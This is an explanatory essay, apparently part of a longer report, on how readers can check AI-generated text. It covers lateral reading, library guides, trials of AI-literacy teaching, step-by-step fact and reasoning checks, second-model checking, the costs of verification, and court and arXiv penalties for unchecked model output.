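Leaving the page was not enough on its own. Stanford News (2017) reports that some historians and students read laterally but searched poorly, for example by not putting quotation marks around an exact phrase. Fact-checkers also know which publications to trust, so their success doesn't show that other people would do as well after a lesson in lateral reading.

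Mike Caulfield, a specialist in digital literacy, built lateral reading into a routine called SIFT, which Oregon State University summarises on its blog:

1. *Stop* and look around before going further.
2. *Investigate* the source and its reputation.
3. *Find* better journalism or research on the subject.
4. *Trace* surprising claims back to where they began.

The second step saves a lot of work on the web, because a reader who learns that a lobby group runs a site can leave without examining any of its claims. It doesn't work on a model's text, which has no author with a reputation to look up. Brandeis University's *Generative AI and Critical Evaluation* says, "We can't check the information by evaluating the credibility of the source." One answer can also mix true and false claims, so readers need to check each claim separately.

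### What libraries and editors recommend

The University of Geneva gives its students a typical procedure. They first split the model's answer into claims specific enough to search for. For each claim, they check reliable sources, ask what assumptions lie behind the prompt and the answer and who might disagree, and then decide whether the claim is true, misleading or false.

The first step is the claim decomposition that automatic checkers also use. The question about assumptions is less obvious but useful, because the user can introduce the error. For example, someone who asks a chatbot how Cassini discovered Titan has named the wrong astronomer, and the answer may repeat the mistake.

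Kalamazoo College gives nearly the same list in nearly the same words, and the University of Maryland's *Assess Content* shares whole sentences with the Brandeis guide. Many library guides have copied or adapted the same text, so agreement between them is weak evidence that their advice works.

Centre College's *Use Generative AI Effectively* tells readers to look for gaps and other perspectives as well as errors. West Hills College's *How can I fact-check the information* recommends searching for a cited paper in Google Scholar or the library catalogue, then reading the abstract to check that the paper is about the right subject. These steps would expose most invented papers, but a paper on the right subject may still not contain the claim attributed to it.

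Editors and style authorities say more about who is responsible for AI-generated material than about how to check it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors holds human authors responsible for any material they produce with AI, and tells them to review it carefully because it can sound authoritative but be wrong. The Modern Language Association, whose citation style is common in the humanities, tells writers to vet the sources a chatbot cites.

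### Advice that has aged

*Evaluate GenAI output*, a guide from California State University, Northridge, tells students to treat a chatbot's answer like "a text that provides no sources". That advice made sense when chatbots wrote only from what they had learned in training. Many now search the web and link to pages, so readers can start with those pages and investigate them using the original SIFT method, instead of searching for evidence from scratch.

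The faults to look for are also different when a tool searches the literature. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from academic search tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit, and reviewed earlier studies. These tools almost never invent references, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation, though a test of 100 references is too small to distinguish a rate of zero from one of 2% or 3%. The remaining faults are small errors in bibliographic details and citations of real papers that do not support the claim. A student who checks only that each paper exists will miss the second kind.

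Some newer teaching material recommends different amounts of checking for different tools. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) tells students to check every reference from a general chatbot. It says that checking a 25% sample is enough for most research purposes when a tool extracts facts directly from a paper.

Checking a random sample of a tool's output is a good way to estimate how often the tool is wrong, but it leaves most of the errors in place. Suppose a tool extracts 100 facts and 4 are wrong. A random sample of 25 will contain one of the errors on average, and 31% of the time it will contain none. If a single wrong figure could change the conclusion of a study, someone should check that figure even if it isn't in the sample.

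Caulfield has also revised SIFT for AI. An early version had three moves, "Get it in, track it down, follow up", according to Simmons University. *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal* moves the check on sources to a later stage. The user first pastes in a claim and largely ignores the reply, then asks for the evidence for and against it. The first exchange gives the model context, so that the second answer addresses the right question.

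In Caulfield's example, a social media post blamed Bowlero for the decline of bowling leagues. The first answer mostly restated the post. The second set out both sides and included the claim that one busy Saturday can bring in about $60,000, while a 36-week league brings in about $50,000 a year. Caulfield notes that the two figures are not quite comparable and that many of the citations were to Reddit. Someone who was merely curious could stop there, but anyone planning to share the figures should find out where they came from.

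The evidence for this method is thin. Caulfield ran more than a thousand tests on Google's AI Mode while working with the company on a curriculum, and found that almost any neutral follow-up question improved the answer on average. A program Caulfield had built graded the answers for relevance, completeness and accuracy. The post doesn't report how many false claims the follow-up removed, or compare the program's grades with those of people.

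### Does teaching lateral reading work?

*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combines 64 trials of source-checking lessons, with 17,120 participants in total, and expresses each result as Hedges' $g$. This is roughly the difference between the trained and untrained groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

Across all the lessons, the average effect size ($g$) was 0.42. For the 14 studies of lateral reading it was 0.55, so the average trained person would score higher than about 71% of untrained people. But results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a small negative effect (−0.34) to a very large positive one (1.44). Lateral reading's advantage over the other methods is also uncertain, because it was statistically significant only at the researchers' lenient 10% threshold.

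Across all the methods, the lessons had a larger effect on how people searched (0.51) than on how well they judged credibility (0.29). This gives some reason to doubt that more searching will by itself lead to fewer mistakes.

Few of the gains have lasted. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* describes a randomised trial with 2,666 adults in Germany. One group learned to judge news outlets by lateral reading, and another learned to search for evidence about specific claims. Both became slightly better at telling good information from bad, though some of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Two weeks later the differences from the control group were no longer detectable, partly because all the groups had improved. The lateral reading lesson also reduced trust in bad sources, while the search lesson increased trust in good ones.

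Nygren and Efimova (2025), in *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, studied 459 students at a Swedish school and found that a fact-checking workshop had not significantly improved their judgments of news three months later. The students also didn't report using verification tools more often. The workshop took about half an hour, plus a class discussion. Earlier research had found a substantial effect from the same workshop soon after students took it. Nygren and Efimova had planned to test 1,000 students, so with the smaller sample they could have missed a modest lasting benefit.

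Longer courses may do better. In *Instruction Increases Canadian Students’ Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues studied 2,278 school students who took a curriculum on investigating sources, checking claims and tracing information to its original context. The students came to prefer lateral reading and used it more. Across the studies Fendt and colleagues analysed, each additional 100 minutes of teaching was associated with an increase of about 0.10 in the effect of lateral reading lessons. Those studies also differed in many other ways, so the extra time may not be the cause.

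Lateral reading also depends on knowledge that a short lesson can't supply. Nygren and Efimova cite research in which people who knew little about a subject left the original page, found poor sources that agreed with it, and ended up misinformed.

### Trials with chatbots

Nearly all of that research concerns websites, news and documents written by people. Trials of teaching people to question a chatbot are newer and smaller, and their results are mixed.

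Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. The control group read a general introduction to ChatGPT. The other group read a longer version, which took about four minutes and explained how the model works, what mistakes it makes and how to use it well. Everyone then attempted eight math puzzles with ChatGPT's advice, which was wrong for four of them. The last row of the table is calculated from the other two.

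| | General introduction | Text on limits and use |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong advice accepted | 56% | 49% |
| Right advice rejected | 19% | 37% |
| Advice correctly accepted or rejected | 62% | 57% |

The longer text made students more suspicious of ChatGPT without making them better at telling when it was wrong. The increase in rejections of right advice was statistically significant, but the small fall in acceptance of wrong advice was not. The trial had too few students to rule out a real benefit of that size or larger. The design also penalized distrust unusually heavily, because students who rejected ChatGPT's answer had to choose from the remaining options and could not return to it after working through the puzzle, even if it was right.

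An experiment with a different kind of AI had a similar result. Peters and Scharlau gave people advice on classifying geometric shapes and made the advice worse as the experiment went on. Urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to reduce it, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a summary by their research centre, TRR 318.

Practice may work better than warnings. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged about 13 to 15. The pupils learned why models make mistakes, then practised predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, judging the answer, and revising the prompt. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information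 the model needed.

| | No workshop (40 pupils) | Workshop (76 pupils) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Poor prompts accepted | 67% | 52% |
| Follow-up question asked after accepting a poor prompt | 28% | 59% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The large change in behaviour led to only a modest improvement in the pupils' answers. One reason may be that a pupil can know an answer is inadequate without knowing what to ask next. Pupils who had not attended the workshop tended to get worse results when they replaced a good prompt with their own, but those who had attended did not.

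School timetables determined which classes attended the workshop, so the two groups may have differed in their knowledge of science. The main analysis also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. The study did not cover checking facts against outside sources, which Clerc and colleagues excluded from their definition of the skill. It therefore supports teaching pupils to notice vague or incomplete answers, but provides no evidence about whether they would notice false ones.

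A much larger trial at Bocconi University, with over 1,000 students, studied critical thinking more broadly. OpenAI's *What students gain from ChatGPT critical thinking training* reports that access to ChatGPT raised the quality of students' work by almost one point on a five-point scale, and that training in causal reasoning had a separate benefit. The trial did not measure whether students caught the model's errors.

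A trial in Chongqing, completed in August 2026, was better designed to test whether the effects of instruction last. According to the AEA RCT Registry, it randomised 24 classes with 480 vocational students. Some classes used generative AI and some did not, and half of each group had four weekly lessons with a step-by-step guide to evaluating advice. The guide gave less support over time, so the researchers could test whether students still followed the procedure without it.

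### Can "always verify" backfire?

Requiring students to check everything a language model writes may make them trust it more. Rowe (2026), in *"Always verify AI" trains students to trust it more, not less*, argues that as models improve, the remaining errors are the ones students can't catch, so students check repeatedly, find nothing, and conclude that the tool is reliable.

If 2% of a model's claims are false, a student who checks 20 of them perfectly has a 67% chance of finding no errors. The student could reasonably conclude that the model is usually right, but would be wrong to infer that the claims that are hardest to check are equally reliable, because students find errors only in claims simple enough for them to verify.

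Rowe gives an argument rather than trial results, and nobody has shown that the instruction to verify increases trust over time. But the argument is a good reason to teach students where errors are likely and how to find them. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* similarly concludes that students who check everything equally hard waste time and don't learn which tools and tasks deserve suspicion.

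In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), 46% of students' comments on how they detect hallucinations described some kind of verification. Of these, 70% described consulting another source, such as lecture slides or a textbook. The other 30% described going back to the same model to repeat the question, ask for a source or ask how confident it was. Repeating a question can expose a guess that changes each time, but it misses any error the model makes consistently.

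A confident tone may discourage checking altogether. The Digital Inquiry Group, which develops lessons in lateral reading, asked students in a pilot study to evaluate a ChatGPT answer that cited no sources. The group suspects that the chatbot's tone sways students much as an authoritative "About" page on a website does (Education Week, 2025).

### A procedure for checking facts

No trial has tested the following procedure as a whole. Each step targets a fault that experiments or audits have found in models' output.

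1. *Rank the claims by the harm an error would do.* A wrong drug dose matters more than the wrong year for a film. Claims that support the main conclusion also belong near the top, because the rest of the text may depend on them. Ranking comes first because few people have time to check everything.
2. *Confirm that each reference exists.* Search for the exact title in quotation marks and compare the authors, year and journal. This takes little time, and a fabricated reference leaves every claim attached to it without support. If the search finds nothing, try the journal's own site and the author's list of publications, since databases miss some real works.
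3. *Open the source and find the supporting passage.* Models often cite real works for claims those works do not make, and a title or abstract may not reveal this. If no passage supports the claim, find another source or remove the claim.
4. *Check numbers, dates, names and quotations at their origin.* Use the statistics agency's table for a statistic, and the transcript or judgment for a quotation. A news article that repeats the same number may have copied the same mistake.
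5. *Ask what has changed since.* Look at the date of the source and search for a newer version. A claim can match its source perfectly and still be out of date.
6. *Look for what is left out.* Read the paragraphs around the supporting passage for conditions such as "probably", "in England" or "in mice". Then search for the strongest evidence against the claim. Omissions are easy to miss because nothing on the page looks wrong.

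If a writer records the link and the supporting passage for each claim, the next reader will not have to repeat the work and can easily see which claims nobody has checked.

### A procedure for checking reasoning

An argument needs a different kind of check, because its facts may all be right.

1. *Write the argument as a list of premises and a conclusion.* This removes words such as "so", "clearly" and "therefore", which can make unrelated statements look connected. If two items on the list mean the same thing, the argument may be circular.
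2. *Ask what would make each premise false.* A premise such as "banning cars from the centre would reduce pollution" would be false if drivers moved to nearby streets and sat in longer queues. The question turns a vague doubt into something to look up.
3. *Seek a counterexample.* Find or imagine a case where all the premises are true and the conclusion is false. A single case proves that the step is invalid. Failing to find one does not prove that the step is valid, but it does give some reassurance.
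4. *Delete sentences that add no claim.* Then read the argument again. If it now looks too short to support its conclusion, the missing support was never there.

Critical thinking courses have long taught versions of these steps, but the chatbot trials above did not test whether the steps help people find faults in a model's arguments.

### Checking the specimen passage

The specimen passage about Titan shows how the two procedures work together. The best place to start is sentence 3, which reports a global ocean, because sentences 4 and 5 both depend on there being water.

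| Sentence | Check | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Size | Compare the diameters of Titan and Mercury in a reference source. | Keep it. |
| 2. Discovery and number of moons | Look up the discoverer and the number separately, and note the date of the number. | Change the name to Huygens and the number to 293, and add the date. |
| 3. Ocean | Find the paper by Petricca and colleagues and read its title and abstract. | Rewrite it to report what they found. |
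| 4. Depth | Search for the journal, then for the authors. | Delete it, including the depth. |
| 5. Life | List the premises and seek a counterexample. | Replace the conclusion with a weaker one. |
| 6. Further study | Look for a claim that is not already in the text. | Delete it. |

Sentence 2 shows why each claim needs a separate check. A reader who confirmed the year 1655 might assume the rest of the sentence was right too. Checking the number of moons also requires two sources or a careful look at the dates.

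For sentence 5, a sealed bottle of sterile water is a counterexample, since it contains liquid water and no life.

The search for omissions turns up something that a check of each sentence would not. Earlier researchers had inferred an ocean, so a fair account should mention the disagreement. A corrected passage might read:

> Titan, the largest moon of Saturn, is slightly larger than the planet Mercury. Christiaan Huygens discovered it in 1655, and Saturn had 293 confirmed moons as of June 2026. Earlier research suggested that Titan has a global ocean beneath its surface. In 2025 Petricca and colleagues reported in *Nature* that it does not, but that its ice probably contains pockets of liquid water. Life as we know it needs liquid water, but finding water would not show that Titan has life.

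### Using a second model as a checker

A second model can find claims to examine in a long text in seconds. It can list every name, date and number, point out where two paragraphs contradict each other, suggest a counterexample, and look for evidence against a claim. It will also catch many of the first model's factual errors because different models often make different mistakes, as Tan and colleagues found.

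Comparing two models' answers doesn't reveal errors that both share, such as an outdated number that both have learned. Web search doesn't fully solve this, because both may find the same source. Two chatbots that consulted NASA's outdated page on Saturn's moons in July 2026 could each have reported 274 and cited a respectable source for it. Their answers would not have been independent confirmations, because both relied on the same page.

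Agreement between models is weak evidence that a claim is true. Disagreement is more informative because it means at least one model is wrong, but it doesn't show which. In both cases, a person should check the claim against a source. The most useful thing to request from a model is the exact passage that supports or contradicts the claim, with a link to the page. If the passage isn't there, the model that checked the claim may be unreliable.

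The wording of a prompt also affects the answer. LLM judges sometimes accept a wrong answer because it comes with a plausible explanation, so it is better to give the second model the claim without the first model's defence of it. A neutral question such as "Who discovered Titan?" is safer than a leading one such as "Cassini discovered Titan, didn't he?" Asking for the best evidence on each side, as Caulfield suggests, also avoids pushing the model towards one answer.

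Nobody has established how much this routine helps ordinary users. The experiment that recorded how people checked a chatbot's answers found no good evidence that a second AI helped.

### When checking costs more than writing

Advice to verify everything usually ignores how long checking takes. West Hills College concedes that checking "can seem like extra work" but promises that students will get faster with practice. Fendt and colleagues suggest that an experienced person can check a website's reputation in about a minute. Checking a claim against a research paper takes longer, roughly five minutes for the two students who tested HalluHard's judge.

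A check is worth making if the expected harm it prevents exceeds its cost:

$$p\,s\,h > c,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the claim is wrong, $s$ is the chance that the check would reveal this, $h$ is the cost of leaving the error in, and $c$ is the cost of the check. Suppose a check takes five minutes and finds 90% of errors, and 2% of similar claims are wrong. It pays off if an uncorrected error would cost more than about four and a half hours of someone's time. A false citation in a court filing easily exceeds that, while a wrong date in a private note usually doesn't.

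The same reasoning helps to decide whether to use a model at all. A model can write a page with 30 factual claims in a minute, but checking them at five minutes each takes two and a half hours. Someone who knows the subject and has the sources open might write the page in less time. That writer takes each claim from a source, whereas someone checking a model's draft has to search for support that may not exist. The checker then has to remove unsupported claims and may need to rebuild the argument without them.

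A model is more likely to save time when checking its output is much easier than writing it. Running a short program can show whether it works, and a person can quickly judge ten suggested titles. Having a model edit one's own draft can also save time, because the writer already knows what the draft should say. Comparing the two versions is still worthwhile, since a model asked only to correct grammar can reverse a premise.

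Speed is the wrong measure when an assignment is meant to teach, because a student who checks a model's essay practises finding evidence for its claims but not deciding what to argue.

### Duties with penalties

Some authors and lawyers must check their work. In American federal courts, anyone who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the legal claims. The rule is much older than chatbots and also applies to people without a lawyer. A judge can penalize the use of an invented case without deciding whether a model or a person invented it.

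In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a person had checked the AI's output against legal databases or printed reports. In June 2025 the High Court of England and Wales warned that lawyers who cite non-existent cases could face proceedings for contempt of court.

In May 2026, the preprint server arXiv clarified its penalties for submissions containing "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check a model's output. Its code of conduct already made every author responsible for the whole paper, "irrespective of how the contents were generated". Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the clarification and said the penalty is severe because "we can't trust anything in the paper" (quoted in FlowingData, 2026).

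The authors receive a one-year ban. After that, a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept their papers before arXiv will. Research Information lists two kinds of evidence that would be enough: fabricated references, and comments from the model that the authors forgot to delete, such as an offer to change a summary. CERN Courier (2026) gives another example of such a comment, an instruction to fill in the real numbers.

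The high standard of proof protects authors whose references are real but hard to find. It also makes the rule laborious to enforce, because a person has to examine each suspected case and arXiv may receive thousands of fabricated references a month. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reported that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could police it at that scale.

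The rule may still deter authors who know that a single search could expose them. The largest audit of arXiv's references ended in August 2025, nine months before the announcement, so it can't show whether fabricated references have become rarer since. The rule also gives authors a stronger reason to confirm that a paper exists than to read it. When an author cites a real paper for a claim it doesn't support, it is much harder to prove "incontrovertibly" that the error is a model's unchecked work, because people have always made that mistake too.
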